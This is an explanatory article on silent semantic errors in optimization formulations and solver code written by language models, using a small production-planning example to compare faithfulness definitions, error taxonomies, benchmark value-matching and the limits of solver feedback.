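# Silent semantic errors in formal models written by language models, and the auditors built to catch them

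## From a written problem to a solver's answer

Mathematical optimization finds the best decision under given limits by expressing the decision as a mathematical problem and computing the solution. *ORLM* (Huang, Tang et al., 2024) describes how the steel company Baosteel used optimization to plan production at its main plant in Shanghai, and how the US Census Bureau used it to schedule field work for the 2020 census. Specialised software called a solver computes the solution, but someone must first translate the situation from ordinary language into mathematics, which usually takes training. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of the commercial users of Gurobi, a leading solver, held advanced degrees.

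Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this translation. The language model reads the problem, writes the mathematics, and writes the program that passes it to a solver. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) notes that some solver vendors already offer assistants that work this way.

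The translation can introduce a silent semantic error, which is a departure from the written problem in a model that still runs and returns an answer. The solver may report "optimal", but its answer is to a different problem. *SemOPT* (2026) similarly separates failures that running the code exposes from errors in code that runs and returns a value but misrepresents the problem. Auditors are systems that look for such errors in finished models. Many consist of one or more language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a code interpreter.

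### The parts of an optimization model

A small planning problem, adapted from Zadorojniy and colleagues, has all the parts:

> A plant makes gearbox housings and mounting brackets. Each unit of either product takes one hour of assembly, and the plant has 8 assembly hours a day. A housing takes 2 machine hours and a bracket takes 1, and the plant has 10 machine hours a day. A housing brings in a profit of 120 dollars and a bracket 90. How many of each should the plant make?

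A natural-language statement of this sort, numbers included, is the description. The formulation is the mathematical model that a person or a language model derives from it:

```
maximize    120x + 90y
subject to   x + y ≤ 8      (assembly hours)
            2x + y ≤ 10     (machine hours)
             x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0
```

The decision variables x and y are the numbers of housings and brackets, which the plant controls. The expression after "maximize" is the objective, which ranks the plans, and the inequalities are the constraints. A plan that satisfies every constraint is feasible. The feasible plans make up the feasible region, here a four-sided area in the plane.

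This formulation is a linear program, because the variables are only multiplied by constants and added up. Every linear program can be written as minimizing cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, where x is the list of decision variables and c holds their coefficients in the objective. Each row of the matrix A forms one constraint with the matching entry of b, while ℓ and u hold the variables' lower and upper bounds. Maximizing profit is the same as minimizing its negative, so the plant has c = (−120, −90), rows (1, 1) and (2, 1) in A, b = (8, 10), lower bounds of zero and no upper bounds.

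Because the objective is linear, some direction raises the profit from any interior plan. The plant can keep moving in that direction until it reaches a constraint, then follow the constraint to a corner. So if the plant's problem has an optimal solution, at least one corner is optimal, and there are only four corners to check.

| Housings, brackets | Assembly hours | Machine hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
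| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 600 |
| (2, 6) | 8 | 10 | 780 |
| (0, 8) | 8 | 8 | 720 |

The best plan is 2 housings and 6 brackets, which earns a profit of 780 and uses all the assembly and machine hours. A constraint is binding if it holds with equality at the optimal solution, as both hour limits do here, and slack if it has room to spare. Zadorojniy and colleagues also consider profits of 140 and 60 in place of 120 and 90. The best corner is then (5, 0), worth 700, and the assembly limit is slack because the plan uses only 5 of the 8 hours. Whether a constraint binds can therefore depend on the numbers in the problem.

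The formulation allows fractions of a housing, which does no harm as long as the best corner has whole numbers. If the plant had only 7.5 assembly hours, however, the linear program would return 2.5 housings and 5 brackets, for a profit of 750. The best plan in whole units would be 3 housings and 4 brackets, for 720, whereas rounding the fractional answer down would yield 690. A mixed-integer linear program adds the requirement that some or all variables be whole numbers. Modellers also use such variables, restricted to 0 and 1, for yes-or-no choices such as whether to open a warehouse.

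### What the solver reports

When a solver stops, it returns a status along with any solution it has found. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists 19 statuses, of which a few matter most. "Optimal" means that the solver has found a solution and established, within numerical tolerances, that no feasible solution of the formulation is better. "Infeasible" means that no values of the variables satisfy all the constraints at once. The plant's model would be infeasible if the plant had also promised a customer nine units a day, because x + y cannot be both at least 9 and at most 8.

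"Unbounded" means that the objective can improve without limit. If both hour limits were missing from the plant's formulation, each extra bracket would add 90 dollars, and the number of brackets would have no limit. Gurobi cautions that this status alone does not prove that a feasible solution exists, and sometimes the solver can determine only that a model is either infeasible or unbounded. Other status codes mean that the solver ran out of time or memory, or ran into numerical difficulties.

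An ordinary programming error, such as a misspelled variable name or a table of the wrong size, can stop the program before the solver receives a problem. The user then sees an error message instead of a solver status.

An execution check uses only whether the code ran and which status the solver returned. A bad status is a useful warning. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues point out that an unbounded result may mean a constraint is missing, and *SemOPT* puts infeasible models in the same class as code that crashes. But some written problems have no feasible solution, and for those "infeasible" is the correct answer.

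### The modelling pipeline

Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, credit OptiMUS with establishing the standard sequence of steps. A language model reads the description and writes a formulation. It then writes the solver code, the program that builds the formulation and passes it to a solver. A computer executes the code, and if the run fails, the error message goes back to the language model for another attempt. For the plant, solver code in the Python language could look like this:

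```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

m = gp.Model()
x = m.addVar(name="housings")
y = m.addVar(name="brackets")
m.setObjective(120*x + 90*y, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
m.addConstr(x + y <= 8, name="assembly")
m.addConstr(2*x + y <= 10, name="machines")
m.optimize()
```

Gurobi keeps variables at zero or above by default, so the last line of the formulation needs no code of its own.

OptiMUS divides the work among several agents. It first splits the description into parameters, constraints, an objective and a short background text, and stores the numerical data separately to keep the prompts short. A manager agent then calls on a formulator, a programmer and an evaluator as often as needed. The evaluator runs the code and reports any error. In one example from AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, the code for a raw-material constraint tried to read a fifth entry from a list of four, and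 Python stopped with an "index out of bounds" message. The programmer agent then received the faulty code and the message, with an instruction to find and fix the mistake.

Later systems get good results with simpler designs. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes OptiCycle, a loop in which a single language model writes code in a Python session that stays open between attempts. The model revises its work using a summary of its recent actions and their results, and has at most ten turns of code. The paper compares OptiCycle with direct generation, in which the model writes one program and gets one run. The comparison used 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks and 11 Qwen models, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 65.2% for a model with 9 billion parameters, and from 66.5% to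 72.5% for the newest model tested, which has 27 billion. In a second version, the model first writes an explicit formulation, which it can revise later. This raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 67.5% but required processing 84% more text, and it improved several other models' accuracy only slightly or not at all.

The loop is worth having, but even the best configuration failed on more than a quarter of its attempts. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from repairing crashes, because Luo and colleagues leave the analysis of individual repairs to later work.

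The repairs the loop can make depend on the feedback from the run. In *TriVAL* (2026), which has a loop of the same type, the feedback consists of runtime errors, faulty calls to the solver's interface, and the solver's status. The loop ends when the code runs without errors or the attempts run out. It does not check whether code that runs is faithful, so *TriVAL* adds separate validation steps to check this. A formulation or program is faithful if it allows the same decisions as the description and ranks them the same way.

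### How benchmarks score an answer

Accuracy figures like these come from benchmarks, which are collections of written problems with reference answers. An early one, NL4OPT, grew out of a 2022 competition. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,101 short linear-programming problems, 289 of them in the test set. The competition compared each entry's objective and constraints, one by one, with those of a reference formulation, and subtracted points for any that were missing or had no match. It did not run a solver to score the entries. The winning team scored 0.899 out of 1.

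One problem can have many correct formulations, though, and comparing them piece by piece is awkward. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling*, instead grade the final answer in their benchmark MAMO, whose optimization part has 652 easy and 211 complex problems. The language model writes its formulation in a standard file format, a solver computes the optimal value, and the grader compares that value with the reference. They assume that a well-constructed model will lead to an accurate solution. The value counts as correct if it differs from the reference by less than one part in ten thousand or, failing that, lies within a small absolute distance of it, at most 0.01. With a reference of 780, the plant's answer would have to be within 0.078 of it.

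A value match is agreement between the returned optimal value and a reference value, and it has become the usual score. In *ORLM*, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 convert the NL4OPT reference formulations into programs, then calculated and checked the optimal values so that NL4OPT could be scored this way. They also introduced IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry, on which an answer counts as correct if its value matches any of the reference values. Luo and colleagues also grade by value, and accept a matching "infeasible" or "unbounded" status where that is the reference answer. They acknowledge that a fuller assessment would also check the decisions, the constraints and the equivalence of formulations, since a wrong model can sometimes return the right number.

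Scores have risen quickly. In the *ORLM* tests on IndustryOR, GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 28%, while human experts averaged 76% and senior undergraduates 44%. By May 2026, *ORPilot* (2026) had reached 75% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% with DeepSeek-Reasoner, excluding problems without a finite optimum. The reference answers also call for caution. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) put IndustryOR's error rate at 54% or more, and *OptSkills* (2026) uses corrected copies of IndustryOR, MAMO's complex set and three other benchmarks.

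### The plant without its assembly limit

Suppose the language model leaves out the line of the plant's solver code that adds the constraint x + y ≤ 8. This would be an ordinary mistake, since Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints first among formulation errors. The limit is also easy to overlook because the number eight appears in the original problem only as the length of the shift, while the machine limit is explicitly called a cap.

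Without the assembly limit, the only remaining constraints are 2x + y ≤ 10 and the two lower bounds of zero. The feasible region grows into a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 10), where the profits are 0, 600 and 900. The solver returns the last corner, 10 brackets and no housings, with the status "optimal". This is correct for the formulation it received, but the plant cannot carry out the plan because ten brackets take ten hours of assembly and it has only eight.

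The code ran and the solver returned a good status, so the execution check passes and the feedback loop has no error message to send back. The reported profit of 900 dollars looks plausible, but it is 120 dollars more than the plant can earn. A benchmark would mark the answer wrong, but only because someone had already worked out the correct profit of 780 dollars. A plant that uses a solver to plan its production has no such number to check against.

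A supervisor who added up the hours would find the mistake in a minute, because this model has only two products and two limits. Models in use can be far larger, and AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention an energy-system problem with 60 pages of documentation. If a model of that size were missing a constraint and the solver still returned "optimal", the error would be much harder to notice.

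## When a formulation is faithful to its problem

It can be hard to tell whether a formulation allows the same decisions as its description and ranks them the same way, because the description is in ordinary language and has no computable feasible region. Four papers from 2026 define faithfulness more exactly, but their definitions give different results for some models.

### Four definitions

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic correctness and silent failure for solver code. Code is semantically correct if it captures all the constraints and objective terms in the description, meaning that its feasible region and objective match those of the intended formulation. A silent failure is code that runs without error and returns a feasible solution but is not semantically correct. The plant's program without its assembly limit fits this definition.

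The explanation is stricter than the phrase it explains because it requires the feasible regions to match. Suppose a program includes both of the plant's hour limits but also an invented cap of one housing a day. The program captures everything in the description, so the cap is an error only because it makes the feasible region too small. With the cap, the best plan is 1 housing and 7 brackets, for a profit of 750 dollars instead of 780.

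*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires the written formulation to be consistent with the description, and the code to be consistent with the formulation. If "exactly two" in the description becomes "at most two" in the formulation, the fault lies between the description and the formulation. If the program never adds a constraint that is in the formulation, the fault lies between the formulation and the code. When the code only copies a mistake from the formulation, the paper's annotators attribute the mistake to the formulation alone. Whoever repairs the model can use this distinction to decide where to start.

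Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, turn the comparison of formulation and code into mathematics. Let F be the set of feasible decisions of a model, and let a ≻ b mean that its objective ranks decision a strictly above decision b. A formulation A and a program B then agree under this condition:

```
A ≡ B   if and only if   F_A = F_B  and  ≻_A = ≻_B
```

The two models must allow exactly the same decisions and rank them in the same order. The comparison holds for one fixed set of numbers.

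This comparison does not use the problem description, so a formulation and a program can agree perfectly while both omit the same rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which translates requirements from the text into logical conditions that every feasible decision must meet. Text that they cannot translate gets the verdict "undecided". The check does not detect restrictions that the model has added. If the formulation and the code both contained the invented cap on housings, they would agree with each other and every plan they allowed would respect both hour limits, so the model would pass both checks.

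Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, treat a description as a family of problems, one for each set of numbers that could appear in it. The wording gives every number a role as a capacity, requirement, rate, cost, reward or share of a total. In the plant's problem, 8 and 10 are capacities, the hours per unit are rates, and 120 and 90 are rewards.

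A model is role-faithful if it optimizes in the right direction and each number appears in it unchanged and only where its role requires. A capacity may appear only on the right-hand side of one "at most" constraint, and a reward only as the objective coefficient of its own product. A number typed into the program when it should be read from the data is an error, even if its value is correct. For example, if a capacity is typed in as 8 hours, the constraint will stay at 8 hours when the plant moves to a longer shift.

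The role definition can miss rules that contain no number. If the plant also had to make at least as many brackets as housings, the constraint would be y ≥ x, and a model without it could still be role-faithful. Li and Hai close this gap with a fuller definition, which requires a model to have the same feasible region as a complete reference formulation over a range of numbers, and the same objective up to a positive scale factor. Their definition can be used only if someone has already written a correct formulation. The role definition also suits short word problems better than large models, because a storage limit that applies in each of twelve weeks belongs in twelve constraints, and the definition provides for only one.

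The table applies the four definitions to the plant's assembly limit. For Li and Hai, it uses the fuller definition and the model the solver runs.

| Model of the plant | Lian and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and Hai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation has the limit, code lacks it | error | error in the code | disagreement | error |
| Both lack it | error | error in the formulation | agreement, but the check against the text can fail | error |
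| Formulation lacks it, code has it | correct | error | disagreement | correct |
| Both have it, but the 8 is typed into the code | correct | no such error type | agreement | error |

The third row matters to anyone who will reuse the written formulation, for instance to rebuild the program next year. A user who only runs the code still gets the right plan for the plant. The fourth row matters only if the numbers will change, as they usually do in a production plan.

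### Different models of the same problem

A usable definition must also accept correct models that look different from the expected one. Zadorojniy and colleagues give the example of a plant that states its profits in another currency and maximizes 1200x + 900y. The best plan is still 2 housings and 6 brackets, but the optimal value is now 7,800, so a check that compares optimal values would reject this correct model. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number never changes which of two plans ranks higher, and Li and Hai prove that the optimal decisions stay the same. If the coefficients were scaled unevenly, as in 1200x + 90y, the solver would choose 5 housings and no brackets.

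A manager who read the 7,800 as dollars would have the right plan but the wrong profit. This is one reason to check the value separately, as Zhang and colleagues do. Subtracting a fixed daily cost of 200 dollars from the objective also doesn't change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues' definition of agreement allows this, but Li and Hai's fuller definition allows only scaling.

The dual problem is a harder case. Every linear program has a dual, which for the plant sets a price u on each assembly hour and a price w on each machine hour:

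```
minimize    8u + 10w
subject to   u + 2w ≥ 120     (housings)
             u +  w ≥ 90      (brackets)
             u ≥ 0, w ≥ 0
```

The hours that go into a product must together be worth at least the profit it brings. Pricing an assembly hour at 60 dollars and a machine hour at 30 meets this condition with the lowest total value for the plant's hours, 8 × 60 + 10 × 30 = 780 dollars. This total equals the maximum profit, as it does for every linear program that has an optimal solution.

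Getting a production plan from the prices 60 and 30 takes one more step. Since both prices are positive, the best plan must use all the available hours of both kinds, and solving x + y = 8 and 2x + y = 10 gives 2 housings and 6 brackets. Zadorojniy and colleagues count the dual as an equivalent model, which is correct if this step is included. The equivalence also depends on allowing fractions of a unit. If the plant had 7.5 assembly hours and could make only whole units, this dual would return 750, but the best plan would earn 720.

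The stricter definitions do not accept the dual. Its profits are on the right-hand sides and its capacities are in the objective, so the model is not role-faithful. Zhang and colleagues' method could not match the housings and brackets to any of the prices and would leave the comparison undecided, which is reasonable for a dual without its recovery step.

Zadorojniy and colleagues use a looser criterion, under which two formulations suit the same problem if they have the same optimal solutions. The criterion makes sense only across all the numbers the model may be given. With profits of 140 and 60 alone, the best plan is 5 housings whether or not the model contains the assembly limit, so the omission would go undetected. Zadorojniy and colleagues likewise treat a model as flawed if it gives the right plan for one pair of profits and the wrong plan for another.

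Extra variables cause less trouble. A modeller might introduce t for the total number of units, add the equation t = x + y, and write the assembly limit as t ≤ 8. Zhang and colleagues compare only the plant's actual decisions, here x and y. A pair (x, y) counts as feasible if some t satisfies all the constraints with it, so the feasible region for x and y is the same as in the original.

Redundant constraints are harmless in the same way, but only while they remain redundant. The row y ≤ 10 adds nothing to the plant's model because 2x + y ≤ 10 already implies it. If the plant doubled both capacities, to 16 assembly hours and 20 machine hours, the best plan would be 4 housings and 12 brackets, for 1,560 dollars. A model that still contained y ≤ 10 would return 5 housings and 10 brackets, for 1,500 dollars. The row may therefore be an error if the definition of faithfulness lets the numbers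 vary, though it is harmless if they are fixed.

### What the description leaves open

The plant's description asks how many of each product to make but never says that the answer must be in whole units. Published practice differs on whether the formulation should require whole units anyway. Lian and colleagues tell their language model to consider the physical context ("can you order 2.7 pallets?") before it chooses a variable type. Li and colleagues list using a continuous variable for a discrete quantity as an error. But when Li and Hai asked language models to judge formulations from NL4OPT, most of the false alarms were about continuous formulations that the judges faulted for not requiring whole numbers, though the reference formulations don't require them either.

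Common knowledge settles some of these cases. Nobody can open 0.4 of a warehouse, so a variable for opening one has to be 0 or 1 even if the text omits this. For the plant, whether x must be an integer depends on what it represents. A value of 2.5 is impossible if x is the number of housings finished today, but if x is an average daily rate, it means five housings every two days. With 8 assembly hours, both versions of the model return the same plan, but with 7.5 hours, their best profits differ by 30 dollars a day. Under a definition that requires equal feasible regions, the two versions differ even with 8 hours, because only one allows 2.5 housings.

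Li and colleagues also count "missing default business rules" as errors. Their example is a flight crew whose chain of duties should normally start and end at its home base, whether or not the description mentions this. By this standard, a faithful formulation must include the rules that people in the trade take for granted, and experts can disagree about what those are.

Sometimes two readings are both defensible. In Zadorojniy and colleagues' original wording of the plant's problem, eight hours is only the length of a shift, and each unit needs an hour "at assembly and inspection benches". The text does not specify how many benches there are or how many shifts the plant runs each day. Their constraint x + y ≤ 8 fits a plant with one bench and one shift. But the text allows ten machine-hours a day, more than one machine can supply in eight hours, so a second shift is a fair guess.

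With two shifts, the assembly limit becomes x + y ≤ 16. It has no effect, because the machine limit already keeps the total at 10 units or fewer. The best plan is 10 brackets for 900 dollars, the same plan that the model with no assembly limit returns. With these numbers, that model allows exactly the right decisions on the two-shift reading but is seriously wrong on the other.

A formulation is therefore faithful or unfaithful to a particular reading of the description. If the wording and common knowledge leave only one sensible reading, the formulation either matches it or doesn't. If two readings remain, the text doesn't determine which is right, so the auditor should ask a question instead of giving a verdict. The plant's manager can answer it by counting the benches and shifts. In other cases the answer may be a matter of policy, and the person responsible for the decision has to choose.

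Research on auditors mostly avoids ambiguous problem statements. Li and colleagues limited their set of correct models to problems whose statements their experts considered materially unambiguous, so their tests on that set do not show how an auditor handles real ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues leave untranslated text undecided, but an ambiguous sentence may still be translated, and whoever translates it chooses one meaning. Li and Hai's verdicts likewise depend on the roles that an annotator or a language model assigns to the numbers.

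Reference answers are not a reliable test of faithfulness either. Li and Hai compared NL4OPT's reference formulations with its published answers on 207 test problems. In 18 of them, the published answer matched neither the continuous optimum nor the whole-number optimum of the reference formulation.

### The OptArgus taxonomy

Li and colleagues sort modelling errors into 83 types, which operations-research experts developed by manually analysing models. The types cover objectives (18), decision variables (18), constraints (31) and the implementation in code (16). The list also organises the work of OptArgus, their team of auditing agents.

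Objective errors include optimizing in the wrong direction, dropping a cost and attaching a coefficient to the wrong variable. If the plant's model swapped the two profits and maximized 90x + 120y, the solver would return 8 brackets and report a profit of 960 dollars, but the plan would earn only 720. Other objective errors occur in problems with several goals, such as minimizing the average delay when the description specifies minimizing the worst-case delay.

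Variable errors occur when the model represents the wrong decisions or lets them take the wrong values. A model of the plant with a single variable for total units would not specify how many are housings. It also could not calculate machine hours, because a housing needs twice as many as a bracket. Similarly, a multi-period model cannot carry stock from one month to the next if a variable lacks an index for the month.

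The constraint family is the largest, with nine groups that range from missing capacity limits to faulty precedence rules in schedules. The plant's missing assembly limit belongs here if it is absent from the written formulation. A constraint can also be too strong. Suppose the model used x + y = 8 instead of x + y ≤ 8. At profits of 120 and 90 dollars, it would still return 2 housings and 6 brackets, and its value would match the correct optimum. At profits of 140 and 60, it would return the same plan, worth 640 dollars, although 5 housings and no brackets would earn 700.

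An implementation error occurs when the formulation is right but the program departs from it. Leaving the assembly limit out of the code is an implementation error if the formulation contains it. Other examples are a loop that creates a constraint for only some of the periods and a whole-number variable declared as continuous.

Neighbouring types can be hard to separate, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Changing "exactly one" to "at most one" could be a misread quantifier, an equality replaced by an inequality, or a constraint that is too weak, and they use almost the same example for all three. They also found no clean way to build examples of 25 types from their 484 certified problems. The four families are more reliable than the 83 types, and the experts labelled only the families for models written by language models.

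### Crashes, bad data, wrong reports and slow models

Some errors in the taxonomy can cause visible failures, so they are not always silent. A solver that accepts only linear models may fail outright when given a nonlinear one, and swapping a variable's upper and lower bounds can leave no feasible solution.

A model can be faithful and still use wrong input data if the mistake is already in the description. If the manager writes 100 machine hours instead of 10, a model that uses 100 is faithful, and checking it against the description will not reveal the mistake. But a program that reads 100 from an old table when the description says 10 has departed from the description, which Li and colleagues classify as an implementation error.

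A program can also solve the right model and report the wrong result. Some programs maximize profit by minimizing its negative. If the plant's program did this without changing the sign back, it would print −780 for a correct plan. It might instead print values left over from an earlier run, which would be harder to notice. Li and colleagues include such mistakes among implementation errors. Zhang and colleagues check the report separately, testing whether the returned decision is feasible, has the stated value and is optimal. Fixing a reporting mistake requires no change to the formulation, but a user who follows the wrong report is no better off than if the formulation were wrong.

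A correct formulation can be slow. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared programs from 11 language models with expert versions on 561 tasks. For every language model, most of the programs that returned the correct value took longer to solve than the expert's. In one task, where several blocks of production shared a labour budget, the formulation from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about 236 times as long to solve as the expert's, which used the dual. The paper allows valid methods to use different variables and feasible sets, but they must return the original decisions, not only the optimal value, when the task asks for them.

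Another of the paper's examples shows how close a slow model can be to a wrong one. Suppose x lies between 0 and 6, and a rule requires x ≤ 2 whenever a yes-or-no variable z equals 1. Modellers often write this with a constant M that switches the rule off when z is 0:

```
x ≤ 2 + M(1 − z)
```

With M = 8 or M = 4, the constraint has exactly the intended effect. But solvers usually begin by letting z take fractional values, and at z = ½, M = 8 allows x to reach 6 while M = 4 limits it to 4. The tighter bound can save the solver a good deal of searching. With M = 3, the constraint would forbid x = 6 even when z is 0, so the model would be wrong.

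*OptArgus* groups constants that are too large or too small under one error type, although only those that are too small change the problem. It also lists unnecessary variables and interchangeable variables that slow the search, despite its own rule that equivalent reformulations are not errors. An auditor that follows the list literally could flag a faithful model for being inefficient. That may be useful advice, but it should not count as detecting a semantic error.

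## Why solver feedback does not reveal the error

Without the assembly limit, the plant's program returns 10 brackets, a profit of 900 dollars and the status "optimal". A better solver would return the same result. The reason follows from three premises:

1. The solver receives only the formal model: the objective, the constraints, the bounds and the variable types.
2. Its output depends only on that model and on the solver's version, settings and hardware.
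3. The description is not part of the model.

The solver's feedback depends only on the model, so it is the same for two different descriptions that lead to the same model. For example, a second plant might send its products to a contractor for assembly, so that machine hours are its only limit. The model that maximizes 120x + 90y subject to 2x + y ≤ 10 is faithful to the second plant's description but not to the first's. For both plants, the solver returns 10 brackets, 900 dollars and the status "optimal". A check that uses only this feedback has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

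### How far the premises hold

Solver code can give the solver slightly more information than the mathematics alone. The plant's program names its constraints "assembly" and "machines", and the solver repeats these names in its reports, but they don't affect which plans are feasible or best. If the assembly constraint were left out, a reader might notice that its name was missing from the reports, but only a reader who had seen the description would expect it there.

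The second premise allows some variation in the plan a solver returns, but none of it depends on the description. If several plans tie for the best, two versions of a solver may return different ones, and a slow computer may reach a time limit with a worse plan than a fast computer would.

The third premise is true of the solver but not of whoever reads its output. A language model that receives the feedback usually still has the description, so it could expose the error by comparing the solver's plan with the text and working out that 10 brackets need 10 hours of assembly. Tests that change a number and solve again also need the description, because the tester has to work out from it how the answer should change.

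One group of Li and Hai's tests relies only on facts that hold for every mixed-integer linear program. For instance, tripling the objective must triple the optimal value, and deleting a constraint can never make the optimum worse. Li and Hai show that these tests can catch a program that misreports its results but cannot detect formulation errors, because the same facts hold for a wrong model as for a right one.

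*OptiRepair* (2026), which repairs supply-chain models, describes solver feedback as "complete, deterministic", in contrast to unit tests, which only sample a program's behaviour. That fairly describes what the solver establishes about the formal model. The solver does not establish whether a feasible plan makes operational sense, so *OptiRepair* adds its own checks for that.

Solver feedback cannot settle whether a model is faithful to the problem description. It can still be evidence of an error, because some results fit hardly any sensible description.

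### What each signal carries

An exception, the error that stops a program, usually points to a line of code. This helps with fixing coding mistakes, but Peran and colleagues attribute only 21–31% of failures to those. The repair can also introduce a silent error. If the line that adds the assembly limit misspells a variable name, either correcting the spelling or deleting the line removes the error message and ends the feedback loop. Deleting the line also removes the limit, and the program then returns 900 dollars.

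"Infeasible" means that no possible plan satisfies all the constraints, and a solver can often narrow down the cause. It can compute an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of constraints and bounds that conflict but stop conflicting if any one is removed. According to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), Gurobi and CPLEX, another commercial solver, have efficient algorithms for this. If the plant had promised a customer nine units a day, the subset would consist of x + y ≥ 9 and x + y ≤ 8. It would not include the machine limit, because nine brackets need only 9 machine hours.

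The subset does not show which of the two constraints is wrong, or whether either is. The language model may have misread nine units a week as nine a day, or it may have used the wrong number of assembly hours. Or the manager may have promised more than the plant can make, in which case "infeasible" is the correct answer.

Published systems treat an "infeasible" status differently. ReLoop, the system of Lian and colleagues, treats it as fatal and has the language model rewrite the code, using the names of the conflicting constraints as a guide, even though the team's own benchmark includes scenarios that are deliberately tight or infeasible. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), unlike ReLoop, does not count a valid "infeasible" or "unbounded" status as evidence that a model is unfaithful.

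The second policy is safer for a plant that has promised too much. A language model told to remove the conflict might delete the assembly limit, and the solver would then return 10 brackets for 900 dollars with the status "optimal". The repair would replace a correct warning with a silent semantic error. Solvers can also restore feasibility by letting a plan break some constraints at a penalty. This keeps the changes small, but the manager should decide whether to break the promise or pay for overtime.

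"Unbounded" can expose a missing constraint, as the plant shows:

| Hour limits in the model | Solver's report |
|---|---|
| Assembly and machine | optimal, 2 housings and 6 brackets, 780 dollars |
| Machine only | optimal, 10 brackets, 900 dollars |
| Assembly only | optimal, 8 housings, 960 dollars |
| Neither | unbounded |

The last report shows that something is missing, but it appears only when both limits are absent, because either limit alone keeps production finite. The repair may also be incomplete. If the language model restores only the machine limit, the status changes to "optimal" and the loop ends without the assembly limit.

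For models with whole-number variables, solvers also report an optimality gap, which is the difference between the value of the best plan found so far and a bound that the solver has proved no plan can beat. With 7.5 assembly hours and whole units, the solver might already have the plan worth 720 dollars while the linear program, which allows fractions, shows only that no plan can exceed 750. The gap is then 30 dollars, or about 4%, until further search proves that 720 is the best. A gap of zero means that the solver has finished this proof for the model it received, so the model without the assembly limit also reaches zero, at 900 dollars. ReLoop records the gap but takes no action on it.

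The remaining signal is the optimal value, which a person can at least compare with experience. But a missing constraint can make this value look better, because it enlarges the feasible region. The highest profit can only rise or stay the same, and the lowest cost can only fall or stay the same. A manager who chose the model with the higher profit would choose the one without the assembly limit.

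In an example from Li and Hai, a bakery chain must choose which of three depots to operate. The correct plan costs 2,760 dollars a week, including 610 to operate the Brook depot. When they deleted the rule that Brook can ship only if it operates, the optimum fell to 2,150 dollars, because Brook could ship without its operating cost being counted. They classify this as an error that execution catches, but the result reveals the error only to someone who already knows the correct cost, since 2,150 dollars a week is also plausible. Some errors do produce an implausible value. A small language model wrote several models of the same problem that failed to tie the stores' demand to the deliveries, so the solver could "supply" the stores at a cost of zero.

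### When a wrong model returns the right value

A reference answer comes from outside the model, so it can reveal errors that solver feedback cannot. But it is a single number, which a wrong model may also return. At profits of 140 and 60 dollars, for example, the plant's optimum is 700 dollars whether or not the model includes the assembly limit.

Let p be the profit on a housing and q the profit on a bracket. Without the assembly limit, the best plan is either 5 housings, worth 5p, or 10 brackets, worth 10q. The 5 housings are optimal whenever p is at least 2q. They are also feasible in the true problem, so in that case omitting the limit leaves the optimal value unchanged. Profits of 140 and 60 meet this condition, but profits of 120 and 90 do not.

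Deleting a constraint that is slack at the optimum never changes the optimal value of a linear program. Suppose deleting it allowed a better solution. Then a short enough step from the old solution toward the better one would improve the objective and still satisfy the slack constraint, so the old solution could not have been optimal.

This reasoning fails for whole-number models because they do not allow short steps. With 7.5 assembly hours available and whole units, the best plan uses only 7 hours. The assembly limit is therefore slack, but deleting it raises the reported profit from 720 to 900 dollars.

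Li and Hai measured how often errors leave the objective value unchanged. From 326 reference models for NL4OPT problems, they created mutants, each a copy with one deliberate error. Across eight kinds of error, 1,321 of 5,545 mutants (23.8%) kept the correct value. The share was 42% when they omitted a constraint and 33% when they attached coefficients to the wrong products. It was 1% when they reversed the direction of optimization, since the best and worst feasible plans rarely have the same value.

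Those errors were artificial, but Li and colleagues found the same problem in formal models written by language models. Their experts reviewed the work of 13 language models on 484 problems. The table gives the results for five of the 13 language models.

| Language model | Answers with the right value | Of these, with an error |
|---|---|---|
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 354 | 110 (31.1%) |
| Qwen3-32b | 343 | 84 (24.5%) |
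| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 437 | 89 (20.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 414 | 21 (5.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 388 | 4 (1.0%) |

Across all 13 models, 580 of the 4,788 answers with the right value (about 12%) contained an error. SIRL, a model trained with rewards based on solver output, ranked first by value match but seventh by the experts' judgment.

These rates depend on how strict the experts are. Li and colleagues count a continuous variable for a discrete quantity as an error even if the optimum happens to be in whole numbers. *SemOPT* found a smaller problem in an audit of 100 linear programs with reference formulations. Its own system matched the reference value on 49, and 47 were correct after people examined the cases where the value check and a comparison of the formulations disagreed. For SIRL the figures were 38 and 36. Value matching was a fairly good guide on this set, but the set was small and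 contained only linear programs.

One of the false matches came from a problem that specifies a total investment of 200,000 yuan. The model treated this figure as an upper limit, but the best plan happened to spend all of it, so the incorrect constraint still gave the right answer for those numbers.

Zhang and colleagues describe problem 71 in IndustryOR, which is about producing boats, planes, trains and trucks. The program returned 623, the same as the reference. But the written formulation required at least as many planes as boats, while the program required at least as many boats as planes. At most one of these constraints can match the problem description, and the value 623 does not show which.

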